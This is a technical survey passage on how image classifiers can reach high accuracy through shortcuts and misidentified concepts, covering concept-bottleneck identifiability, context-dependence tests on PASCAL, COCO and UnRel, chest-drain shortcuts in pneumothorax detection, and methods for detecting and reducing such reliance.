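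Every GTSRB image of a given sign type has the same concept labels, so the dependent and independent groups contain different types of sign, and some types may be harder to read. The usual CUB labels are also identical for every bird of a species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that recognizing the species is therefore enough for perfect accuracy on the attributes.

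Some correlation between labels is expected, since birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) therefore measure how far a network's scores go beyond the correlations in the data. They first train a small model to predict each true label from each other true label, which gives a table of what the correlations alone allow. They then repeat this using the network's scores as inputs instead of the true labels, and measure the distance between the two tables. Each entry is an AUC, the chance that a random image with the target label gets a higher value than a random image without it. In the photographs of rooms, the true *keyboard* label predicts *monitor* with an AUC of 0.83, but the monitor detector's keyboard score predicts it with an AUC of 1, so the score carries information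 about monitors that the true keyboard label does not. Accuracy can miss such differences entirely. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two networks on toy data with three independent concepts that had the same accuracy but very different correlations among their scores.

Researchers have been slow to adopt these measures. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) finds that researchers still mostly use accuracy alone to judge networks that predict named concepts before the final label, and that high accuracy can coincide with weak grounding. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) states that the field still lacks a systematic way to tell whether such a network learned its concepts as intended or through spurious correlations.

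### Baselines to compute first

Three baselines need only the labels and the network's answers on the test images.

1. Base rate. For each label, work out the accuracy of always giving the commoner answer and put it next to the network's accuracy, along with the recall. *Wearing lipstick* passes this check easily, at 95% against 53%, and it is also the label whose score hardly changed in AlexNet when Zhang, Wang and Zhu hid the mouth. Passing excludes a constant answer and nothing more.

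2. Each label predicted from the other labels. Train a small classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict each label from the true values of all the others, and test it on the same images as the network. Its accuracy estimates how well a network could do by detecting everything except the thing in question. Unlike a list of pairwise correlations, this baseline can pick up mixtures such as a monitor on a desk, provided that both are among the labels.

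3. Accuracy per co-occurrence group. For each label and its most frequent companions, sort the test images into the four cells and count them. Report the recall where the companion is missing and the rate of false alarms where only the companion is present. Give the counts as well, because the cells that matter most are often tiny. A network that really finds a quarter of the keyboards without monitors would still miss all ten of them about 6% of the time. If a cell is empty, somebody has to find or make the images to fill it.

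## When the labels could pin down the concepts

The best argument for inferring concepts from accuracy is that, with enough labels and enough variety in the images, the only solution left would be the one the annotators had in mind. Engineers can train on images that fill the empty cells, as well as test on them, to rule out wrong solutions. For example, thousands of photographs of painted lips on pale faces would rule out using rosy cheeks to detect lipstick. Extra labels also rule out wrong solutions, because a feature used for several labels is more constrained than a feature used for one.

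The argument does work when a concept is identifiable, which means that the data and the training objective together determine it, up to harmless changes such as renaming. Otherwise the task is underspecified. Several solutions fit the data equally well, and the one a network learns depends on something other than the labels, such as its random starting weights or a tendency of training to favour simple functions.

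### Right answers through the wrong concepts

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) works out these conditions for concept-based models. These networks have one layer for concepts and a final layer that computes the label from the concept layer's values alone. Engineers may write the final layer's rule or let the network learn it. In the cases that matter here, they give the network the labels but not the concepts.

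One task is to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The intended concepts are the two digits. But a network that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 also gets every answer right, because the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of its parts. This is a reasoning shortcut, a solution that predicts the labels perfectly through concepts with unintended meanings. Similarly, a driving system whose rules tell it to stop for pedestrians and for red lights can confuse the two and still stop every time.

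Unlike the proxies in the previous section, a reasoning shortcut needs no correlation in the data. The digit network can confuse 3 with 7 even if the training set contains every pair of digits equally often. More images of the same kind will never correct this confusion, because 3 and 7 always have the same effect on the label.

### Counting the solutions that fit

A small example shows how much each extra label helps. Suppose photographs may contain a keyboard, a monitor, both or neither, and the only label is the exclusive-or of the two, which is true when exactly one is present. The concept layer has two yes-or-no units, one intended for *keyboard* and the other for *monitor*, and the engineers have fixed the final layer to compute the exclusive-or of those units.

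A photograph can show only a keyboard, only a monitor, both, or neither. The network can represent each of these four situations as any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 deterministic maps from true concepts to learned ones. When a photograph shows exactly one object, the label is right if the network outputs either "keyboard only" or "monitor only". Otherwise, the label is right if the network outputs either "both" or "neither". Each situation therefore has two acceptable representations, so 2⁴ = 16 maps give perfect accuracy. Only one of them is the intended map. Another outputs "keyboard only" for every photograph with one object and "neither" for the rest, so its monitor unit never switches on.

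Adding a second label, "both present", which the final layer also computes from the two units, fixes how the network represents "both" and "neither". The network can still represent each of the other two situations as either "keyboard only" or "monitor only", which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 maps. Adding *keyboard* as a third label separates those two situations and leaves only the intended map.

Restricting the architecture can also rule out many of the unintended maps. If the keyboard unit can depend only on whether there is a keyboard, and the monitor unit only on whether there is a monitor, the exclusive-or label alone leaves two possible maps, the intended one and one in which each unit switches on when its object is absent. The second map fits because reversing both units leaves the exclusive-or unchanged.

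These counts assume that all four situations occur in training. If no training photograph shows a keyboard without a monitor, nothing constrains how the network represents that situation, and the counts change as follows.

| What constrains the network | All four situations seen | Keyboard alone never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or label | 16 | 32 |
| Exclusive-or and "both present" | 4 | 8 |
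| Those two and *keyboard* | 1 | 4 |
| Exclusive-or label, each unit limited to its own object | 2 | 2 |

Even with all three labels, four maps fit every training photograph, and they also agree on every test photograph from the same source. But given a keyboard without a monitor, one of them detects the keyboard and another detects nothing. More labels can't make up for the missing photographs, but the limit on the architecture can, because each unit can then apply what it learned about its object in other photographs to the new situation.

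### When the network also learns the rule

If the network learns its final layer, more mistakes are compatible with perfect accuracy, because a mistaken rule can compensate for mistaken concepts. In the same example, suppose the final layer answers "yes" to k of the four possible pairs of unit values. Each of the two situations labeled "yes" can then map to any of those k pairs, and each of the other two to any of the remaining 4 − k, which gives k²(4 − k)² maps. There are four such final layers for k = 1, six for k = 2 and four for k = 3, so 4 × 9 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 9 = 168 combinations of map and rule have perfect accuracy.

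Eight of these count as correct. Bortolotti and colleagues say that a network has the intended semantics if each learned concept matches one true concept, up to reordering and relabelling of its values, and the final layer undoes those changes before applying the true rule. Swapping the two units or reversing either of them is therefore harmless if the final layer undoes the change. The other 160 are joint reasoning shortcuts, compared with 15 shortcuts when the engineers fix the rule.

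For the digit task with only a few digits allowed, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts with a fixed final layer and about 100,000 with a learned one. The practical difference is smaller, since most of the solutions in the second count differ only in how the final layer would treat concept values that the network never produces. Ignoring such differences leaves a little over a hundred.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which a learned final layer is safe. It assumes that the image determines the true concepts, that the true concepts determine the label, and that the final layer never becomes more confident when the concept layer splits its probability between two values that lead to different labels. Under these assumptions, if a task has no deterministic joint reasoning shortcuts, every network that fits the data as well as possible has the intended semantics. With a fixed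 final layer, the corresponding test is whether any map other than the intended one gives perfect accuracy.

The requirement about hedging is mild. When Bortolotti and colleagues checked a trained network with an ordinary learned final layer, 95% of the pairs of concept values satisfied it, and the rest missed by a tiny margin. The other conditions are harder to meet. A photograph doesn't always show whether someone is wearing lipstick, and a network that still makes errors on that label has not fitted the data perfectly.

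The example with separate units meets the condition on shortcuts. If each unit can depend only on its own object and the network sees all four situations, four solutions fit, and all of them have the intended semantics. If the photographs of keyboards without monitors are left out, eight solutions fit. All eight have the right concepts, but four have the wrong rule, "a monitor and no keyboard" instead of "exactly one of the two".

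### How trained networks behaved

Training won't necessarily find a shortcut just because one exists. To test whether it does, Bortolotti and colleagues trained several kinds of concept-based model without concept labels, matched the learned concepts to the true ones as well as they could, and computed F1 scores for both labels and concepts, where 1 is the best possible score. The table compares DeepProbLog, which is given the true rule, with a network that learns its rule.

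| Task | Rule | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | given | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sum of two digits | learned | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd | given | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Whether the sum is odd | learned | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Class of a scene with 2 to 4 simple objects | given | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Class of a scene with 2 to 4 simple objects | learned | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| What a driver should do | given | 0.69 | 0.44 |
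| What a driver should do | learned | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The digit sum and parity tasks make the cleanest comparison because they use the same images and concepts and differ only in the label. The sum has no shortcuts when the network reads each digit separately with the same component. If the rule is given, only 0 + 0 makes 0, which fixes the reading of 0. Then 0 + 7 = 7 fixes the reading of 7, and the same reasoning applies to every other digit. Parity allows many shortcuts, and the networks used them. Two of the systems that learned their own rules used only about two of the ten digit values, which is all that parity requires. The driving results are weaker evidence because those networks didn't predict the labels well either.

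The same comparison is the best experimental support here for adding labels, because a label with 19 possible values constrains the digits far more than a label with two. For adding separate tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues rely on the counting argument that a network solving several tasks with the same concepts has to satisfy all of their rules at once. They add that it can be hard to collect enough tasks that share concepts but are sufficiently different.

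Limiting the architecture helped less than the keyboard example might suggest. All of their networks processed each digit or object separately, including those that failed on parity. A unit that merges the two values of a yes-or-no concept carries no information, but a network can merge most of the ten digit values and still keep everything needed to predict parity.

Concept labels helped the most. As Bortolotti and colleagues gave the parity network more of them, both its concepts and its rule improved. Three methods that don't use concept labels improved neither, even in combination: training the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, rewarding it for using all the concept values, and training it to give similar concepts for altered copies of an image. The last method stopped the network from merging digits but did not make it identify them correctly.

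Complete concept labels were not enough when the training set lacked a combination of concepts. In another version of the parity task, the training set contained every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A network can fit this set by subtracting the second digit's parity (0 for even, 1 for odd) from the first's, but this rule gives −1 on the missing pairs. Without extra supervision, the network's label score was 0.99 on the kinds of pair in the training set and 0.01 on the missing kind. Labelling every digit raised the score on the missing kind only to 0.40. Training the final layer directly on correct digits and their labels, without labelling the digits in the images, left that score at 0.01. Using both kinds of supervision raised it to 0.97.

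### Layers without assigned concepts

In the face and bird networks of the earlier sections, the concept is usually a label itself. This matches the most favourable labelling in the keyboard example, where only one map fits as long as every combination occurs. But the label then pins down only the network's output. The theorem concerns a layer that the engineers have set aside for concepts, and the intermediate layers of an ordinary CNN have no such assignment. Their features can take any form that lets later layers compute the right answer.

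The exclusive-or shows how different those forms can be. Write g₁ for the keyboard and g₂ for the monitor, each 0 or 1. A network with two intermediate units that replace negative totals with zero can compute the label in at least two ways:

- One unit computes max(0, g₁ − g₂), the other computes max(0, g₂ − g₁), and the output is their sum.
- One unit computes max(0, g₁ + g₂), the other computes max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 1), and the output is the former minus twice the latter.

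The units of the first network stand for "keyboard only" and "monitor only". In the second network, one unit counts the objects and the other stands for "both". The two networks give the same output in all four situations, so neither labels on that output nor more photographs could distinguish them. A probe could recover *keyboard* from the first network's layer in only three of the four situations, because both units are zero whether the photograph shows both objects or neither.

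In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found differences of this kind on a larger scale by comparing two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input on the grid. Each internal unit's responses can also be drawn as a picture, showing how strongly the unit responds at each pixel.

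The original skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites as parents, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced the images. Kumar and colleagues took an equivalent of the skull's network with ordinary layers, randomised its weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The trained network drew an effectively identical skull.

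The two networks were very different internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's units showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, here the symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

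Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, some single weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways with no clear meaning. They chose the examples in their paper to show both networks at their best, and published all the others.

One objection is that the trained network may contain the same tidy features spread across its units, and that a different choice of axes would reveal them. Kumar and colleagues used the main directions of variation in the activations as axes and still found disorder. They also moved the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, but the trained one didn't. These results make a simple rotation of the axes an unlikely explanation, though they don't rule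 out every more complicated rearrangement.

The experiment shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different features, but it is much weaker evidence about what CNNs usually learn. Each network draws a single picture, and the target came from a network whose features were already well organized, so a well-organized solution was known to exist. Nobody knows in advance whether one exists for forty face attributes. Kumar and colleagues also leave open whether training on many skulls would lead a network to represent symmetry once and reuse it. Better performance alone would not settle this. They report that the language model GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. GPT-4 may have one procedure for adding, or several that cover more cases than GPT-3's did.

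### Can ordinary training find better features?

Later work suggests that fracture is not an inevitable result of gradient descent. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same kind of picture while varying the number of layers and the connections between units. They scored each network by the share of its nonzero weights they could disturb while an image-reading AI model still recognized the object. Three standard methods of removing connections all gave scores of 0. Repeatedly removing units that closely resembled others in the same layer, and then retraining, gave scores above 0 on all three test images, though only 0.05 to 0.07 with the weakest optimizer. For each image, scores peaked at a particular depth and were lower in shallower and deeper networks. They did not test CNNs, because it is unclear what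 a well-organized solution would look like in one.

An extra training penalty can also help. In *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the skull paper, ordinary training again gave fractured features, this time for a butterfly. Sheppard and colleagues then added a second, small network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalized the first network when the reconstruction failed. This produced more symmetric features and a nearly identical butterfly, though not from every random start. So a training choice can change a network's features while barely changing its output. Evolution also seems able to produce less fractured features without humans choosing the images. Sakana AI reports in *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* that a skull bred by AI agents also changed smoothly when disturbed and was less fractured than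 one made by gradient descent.

The most encouraging evidence comes from sequences rather than pictures. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated data from five independent hidden processes and merged their outputs into single symbols, so that nothing in the data marked the five parts. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol. Tracking every combination of the processes would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. After training, the activations used about 11 dimensions and represented the processes in nearly separate directions. When Shai and colleagues added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, the networks still tracked the processes separately at first and only later used more dimensions. Training can thus favour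 a separation that the labels don't require, at least when the data consist of separable parts.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) also gives some reason for optimism. It shows that certain deep linear networks trained with stochastic gradient descent learn the same representation up to rotation and scaling, even when their architectures differ. CNNs are not linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Even where it applies, a rotation can mix every unit with the others, so the same unit may stand for different things in two networks.

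## Testing on images where a concept appears without its usual companions

Researchers can look for photographs of an object without its usual companions, or make them by erasing or adding something, and then compare the network's scores. The comparison requires access only to the network's inputs and outputs, not its layers.

### The horse label and the copyright tag

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a multi-label benchmark of 9,963 photographs and 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) compared two classifiers on it. One was a CNN trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL images. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, which takes hand-designed measurements of small image patches, summarises how they differ from typical patches, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. It is not a neural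 network.

The benchmark uses average precision instead of accuracy. The CNN and the Fisher vector classifier scored almost the same on the horse label, at 81.60 and 80.45 out of 100, but the CNN was well ahead over all 20 labels combined, at 72.12 against 59.99.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then traced each score back to the pixels with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score for one label and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. The basic rule is

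R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_h z_hj) · R_j

where z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance already assigned to unit j. Repeating this down to the image gives a heatmap in which the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score. For the CNN, the relevance lay on the horse. For the Fisher vector classifier, almost all of it lay in the bottom left corner of the photograph, on a copyright tag.

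A heatmap only suggests what a classifier relies on, so Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested this by editing the pictures. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, they report that about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag, which nobody had noticed in years of using the benchmark. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the CNN's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labeled it "horse".

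Four-fifths of the horse photographs lack the tag, so it cannot account for the whole score of 80.45. Many of these photographs show jumping competitions, and in those the classifier used the hurdles.

The CNN also used a shortcut, for the aeroplane label. It accepted only square images, so the engineers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. Photographs of aeroplanes in a clear sky therefore had smooth blue bands at the top and bottom, and in one group of aeroplane photographs, much of the relevance in the heatmaps was on those bands. Padding with random noise lowered the aeroplane score sharply, while padding with sky blue lowered it much less. Sky-blue padding also raised the aeroplane score of photographs without an aeroplane. The researchers missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 labels, and found it only after a program grouped similar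 heatmaps.

They also measured context use for each label by dividing the average relevance per pixel outside the box around the object by the average inside it.

| Label | Average precision, Fisher vector | Average precision, CNN | Context ratio, Fisher vector | Context ratio, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.1 | 88.1 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
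| Chair | 51.9 | 51.0 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Sheep | 49.6 | 74.0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The boat ratio reflects the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on water to recognize boats. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". But the ratio averages over many pixels and photographs, so it can miss a shortcut that is small or occasional. For example, the horse ratio of 0.40 is unremarkable despite the tag, and the CNN's lowest ratio is for the label with the padding shortcut.

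### Removing one object at a time

Erasing a copyright tag leaves the horse intact and the picture believable. Erasing a monitor from a desk is harder, and Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, automated it for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled kinds of object. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Mask. COCO includes the outline of every labelled object. They enlarged the outline of the object they wanted to remove by a few pixels and blanked out everything inside it. They left alone any object that filled 30% of the photograph or more.
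2. Inpaint. A second network filled the hole with plausible background. Nobody had tuned this network to change the classifier's answers.
3. Rescore. They ran the classifier on the original and on each edited copy.

Take the keyboard label. Let S(I) be the classifier's keyboard score for photograph I, before the sigmoid. Let I − k be the photograph with the keyboard removed, and I − c the photograph with the keyboard still there but a companion c removed. A classifier that is robust to context should satisfy

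S(I − c) ≥ S(I − k) for every companion c in the photograph.

Any version of a photograph that still contains the keyboard should score at least as high as the version without it. The strict violation rate is the share of keyboard photographs in which the lowest of the scores S(I − c) falls below S(I − k). A softer version uses the average of those scores instead of the lowest. The strict rate tends to be higher for crowded scenes, since each extra companion adds another score that could fall below S(I − k).

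In one photograph, the keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the keyboard in place and the monitors removed. Both scores are above zero, so the classifier detected a keyboard in both versions, but the version without one scored higher. The invented monitor detector from the earlier section on accuracy would violate the inequality in 90 of its 100 keyboard photographs. The other ten contain no monitor to remove, so they could not produce a violation.

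Shetty and colleagues' baseline was a CNN with a mean average precision of 0.60, close to the published figure for its design. Averaged over the labels, it violated the strict test in 34% of cases and the softer one in 24%. Some labels had much higher violation rates. On *mouse* (the computer kind), the classifier had an average precision of 0.88 but violated the strict test more than 90% of the time. *Keyboard*, *sink* and *tennis racket* all had average precisions above 0.8 and violation rates above 50%.

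They then retrained the classifier in two ways. The first added copies of the training photographs with a randomly chosen object and its label removed. The second also penalised violations by adding max(0, S(I − k) − lowest S(I − c)) to the training loss for each object present.

| Training | Mean average precision | Strict violations | Softer violations | Photographs with one labelled object | UnRel |
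|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 34% | 24% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Random removals | 0.61 | 32% | 22% | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Robustness constraint | 0.60 | 25% | 14% | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The constraint cut strict violations from 34% to 25% at the same precision, and for *mouse* from 95% to less than 36%. Two classifiers with equal scores can therefore depend on context to very different degrees. However, the violation rate fell partly by design, because the penalty targets the same inequality used to count violations.

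The last two columns are better evidence of a general improvement, since they come from unedited photographs. UnRel contains 1,071 photographs of objects in unusual situations. Random removals barely changed the violation rate but gave the best result on UnRel, so the violation rate is an imperfect guide to how well a classifier handles real photographs of unusual scenes. The ordinary classifier also scored higher on photographs with a single labelled object than on those with several (0.57), perhaps because lone objects tend to be larger and clearer. An average over all "objects without companions" would therefore have hidden the failure on *mouse*.

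### Editing artefacts

When the inpainting network removes an object from a photograph, it may also leave a blur, a stray shadow or a patch of overly smooth texture, and the classifier may be responding to these flaws.

The inequality partly guards against flaws introduced by editing, because both sides use an edited picture. But the two edits can differ in size. Removing a monitor leaves a bigger hole than removing a mouse, and a badly filled hole next to the mouse could lower the mouse's score for reasons unrelated to context. Training on edited pictures also risks teaching the network to treat a smooth, mouse-shaped patch as a sign that there is no mouse.

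Shetty and colleagues respond with a second experiment, on a network that assigns a label to every pixel. Removing an object disturbed the labelling of a few specific other objects but not most others. They argue that if inpainting artefacts were responsible, every removal should have disturbed the labelling. This makes a general sensitivity to inpainting unlikely, but it doesn't exclude artefacts that matter only for certain pairs of objects. Shetty and colleagues also didn't make the same check for the multi-label classifier.

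A more direct check is to repeat the edits with a different inpainting network. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which compares how people and vision-language models describe scenes, did this with an inpainter built on a different principle, and its main findings held. Researchers can also use unedited photographs. In Shetty and colleagues' pixel-labelling experiment, the overlap between the predicted and true pavement (1 is perfect) was 0.67 in street photographs with cars and 0.40 in those without. Unedited photographs have no editing artefacts, but streets without cars may also differ in width, lighting or surroundings. Edited and unedited pictures have different weaknesses, so a dependence that appears in both is hard to dismiss.

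### When context is legitimate evidence

People also use context to recognize objects. A grey smudge is probably a computer mouse if it's beside a monitor, but probably not if it's on a beach. A classifier that ignored context would make more mistakes on ordinary photographs, so violating the inequality is not automatically a fault.

The invented keyboard photographs show how far this goes. Monitors appear in 90% of the photographs with a keyboard and in 5% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, seeing a monitor multiplies the odds of a keyboard by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and seeing no monitor multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Now let L₁ be the factor by which the visible keyboard itself changes the odds, and L₀ the factor for the empty patch of desk after its removal. If the two kinds of evidence are independent given the label, an ideal classifier satisfies the inequality only when

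0.105 · L₁ ≥ 18 · L₀, which means L₁/L₀ ≥ 171.

A large, sharp keyboard easily provides evidence of that strength, but a tiny or half-hidden one may not. In that case, even a classifier that weighs all the evidence correctly will violate the inequality. This could explain some of the violations for *mouse*, since a computer mouse is small and Shetty and colleagues reduced their images to 256 by 256 pixels. It is a less convincing explanation for a violation rate above 90%, especially since retraining brought the rate below 36% without reducing overall precision.

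Shetty and colleagues give examples of both harmless and harmful dependence on nearby objects. Removing a plant from an image changed the pixel-labelling network's labelling of the pot in 50% of cases, often to "trash can". They consider this reasonable because an empty pot looks like a bin. Removing a car changed the labelling of the road in 21% of cases and of the pavement in 22%. The network was using cars to tell roads from pavements, which could be catastrophic in a self-driving car on an empty street.

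These examples differ in whether the statistical link will hold where people use the network and in how serious the mistakes are when it doesn't, rather than in how strong the link is. For example, a monitor is good evidence of a keyboard in offices like those in the training set but poor evidence in an electronics warehouse.

Legitimate or not, the monitor remains a proxy, so a feature that responds only to monitors does not encode *keyboard*.

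### Separating an object from its context

Singh and colleagues tried to reduce the network's dependence on context without losing the benefits of context. Their first method penalised overlap between the heatmaps of an object and its companion, so that the network would use different parts of the image to detect skis and skiers. This helped when the companion was absent but reduced precision somewhat when it was present, apparently because the companion's surroundings also contain useful information.

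Their second method, called feature-split, works on the network's last layer before the scores. In their network, this layer produces 2,048 numbers for each image, and the score for a label is a weighted sum of them. Singh and colleagues divided the numbers at random into two halves, x_o and x_s, so that

score = w_o · x_o + w_s · x_s.

When a training photograph shows skis without a person, the method replaces x_s with its recent average and leaves the weights w_s unchanged, so the network learns from that photograph only through x_o. Such photographs are rare, so they also count for more in the training loss. For all other photographs, and in every test, the network uses both halves. Heatmaps drawn separately for the two halves suggest that x_o came to respond to the object, such as a car, and x_s to its surroundings, such as the road.

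Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the experiments from scratch in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* because the original code was not public. The table gives scores for the standard network, then for feature-split. The UnRel scores cover only the three categories that UnRel shares with the 20 worst cases in COCO-Stuff.

| Test images | Singh and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
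| COCO-Stuff, companion absent | 24.5 → 28.8 | 23.9 → 28.1 |
| COCO-Stuff, companion present | 66.2 → 66.0 | 65.0 → 64.8 |
| Clothing attributes, companion absent | 4.9 → 9.2 | 7.0 → 12.2 |
| Animal attributes, companion absent | 19.4 → 20.8 | 19.5 → 19.2 |
| UnRel | 42.0 → 52.1 | 43.0 → 49.9 |

(The clothing figures are recall among the network's three highest-scoring labels. The others are mean average precision.)

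The reproduction confirmed the gains on everyday scenes, clothing and UnRel, but found no gain on animals. It also weakened the case for choosing feature-split over simpler methods. Giving ten times the weight to photographs without the companion raised the clothing score to 29.5, far above feature-split's 12.2, though it lowered precision on COCO-Stuff photographs with the companion to 60.0. Another simple method is to drop every training photograph in which an object appears with its companion. In the original study, this left precision with the companion present at only 28.7, but Kim and colleagues measured 59.6. They also found that it slightly beat feature-split on COCO-Stuff photographs without the companion, at 29.0 against 28.1.

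They also tested the method's two parts separately. Without the extra weight on rare photographs, feature-split scored 23.6 on COCO-Stuff objects without their companions, slightly worse than the standard network. The extra weight without the split scored 24.0, practically no improvement. The gain therefore depends on having both parts. It also depends on where the split falls, since giving x_o 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers instead of half reduced the score to 21.7.

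Some of these figures are based on very few photographs. For example, only nine pictures in the COCO-Stuff test set show skis without a person. Even after the improvement, precision on images without the companion is less than half of that on images with it, so the method only partly separates the two concepts.

Researchers still use this test. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) evaluates on the same biased categories and expands the training set with generated pictures of an object without its companion. *Stranger Things* (2026) notes that reliance on companions is well documented in older designs but less so in newer ones. It applies one diagnostic to five families of models and adds a benchmark of combinations not found in natural photographs.

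### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In medical images, a companion can appear because doctors have already diagnosed the condition. The ChestX-ray14 dataset contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, each labelled for 14 conditions. One is pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

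In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a 121-layer CNN trained on this collection. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain. He then marked which pneumothorax cases in the test set had one, and 80% did. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

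A chest drain is strong evidence of pneumothorax, so it is statistically sound for a network to use it. But doctors insert the drain after they have found the condition, and the network is needed for untreated patients. The overall score mostly reflects patients who have already been treated.

The gap in AUC does not prove that the network relies on drains. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax undrained, and a small one is harder to see, so even a network that ignored drains might do worse on those cases. Other evidence makes reliance more likely. *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (2018) shows two test images where a network trained on the same collection activates most strongly around the drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a smaller gap after training on another collection, CheXpert, where the AUC was 0.85 with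 drains and 0.77 without.

The gap is not always large. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that first outlines the lungs and then classifies them, including the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. The paper reports comparable performance with and without chest tubes. The cleanest test would be to erase the chest tube from an X-ray without changing the lung, then score the image again, as Shetty and colleagues did with monitors.

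Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also looked for the problem without a radiologist's help. They used a standard algorithm to cluster all the pneumothorax cases by the network's last internal activations. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the cases had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. The activations therefore differ systematically between cases with and without drains, though the size of the pneumothorax could also contribute to the difference. The same procedure failed to isolate the problem groups in a collection of bone X-rays, so finding no suspicious cluster is only weak evidence that the problem is absent.

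Drains remain a standard test case, but CheXpert has no drain labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) therefore trained a drain detector to supply them, and discarded every X-ray for which the detector's prediction was uncertain.

### Locating a shortcut that nobody can see

A drain or a copyright tag is easy to erase from an image once someone has spotted it. A patient's sex also affects how a chest X-ray looks, but there is no single object to erase. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for such cases that compares heatmaps from three networks.

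OSCAR uses three networks: the one under test, one trained on the same task with data in which the suspected attribute is balanced across the labels, and one trained to predict the attribute itself. For every test image, OSCAR divides each network's heatmap into the same set of regions and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes each region's median rank across all images to get one ranking per network.

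If the tested network uses the attribute as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute network. The rankings may also be similar without a shortcut, since both networks may rely on the middle of the picture. OSCAR therefore uses the balanced network's ranking to predict each of the other two, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what remains. A partial correlation near 1 means that the tested network differs from the balanced one in the same regions that reveal the attribute.

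Achara and colleagues planted shortcuts to see whether the method would find them. From CelebA they built a training set of 10,000 faces in which all but 25 of the blond people were women and all but 25 of the others were men. From CheXpert they built a similar set linking fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) to the patient's sex. With a 50-layer CNN, the partial correlation was 0.96 for the faces and about 0.91 for the X-rays. As they raised the share of exceptions in the training data to as much as 40%, the correlation fell to around zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

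The method also maps how much each region adds to the correlation. For the faces, the map highlighted the lower part of the face, which is useful for telling men from women but not for judging hair colour. For the X-rays, much of the image contributed.

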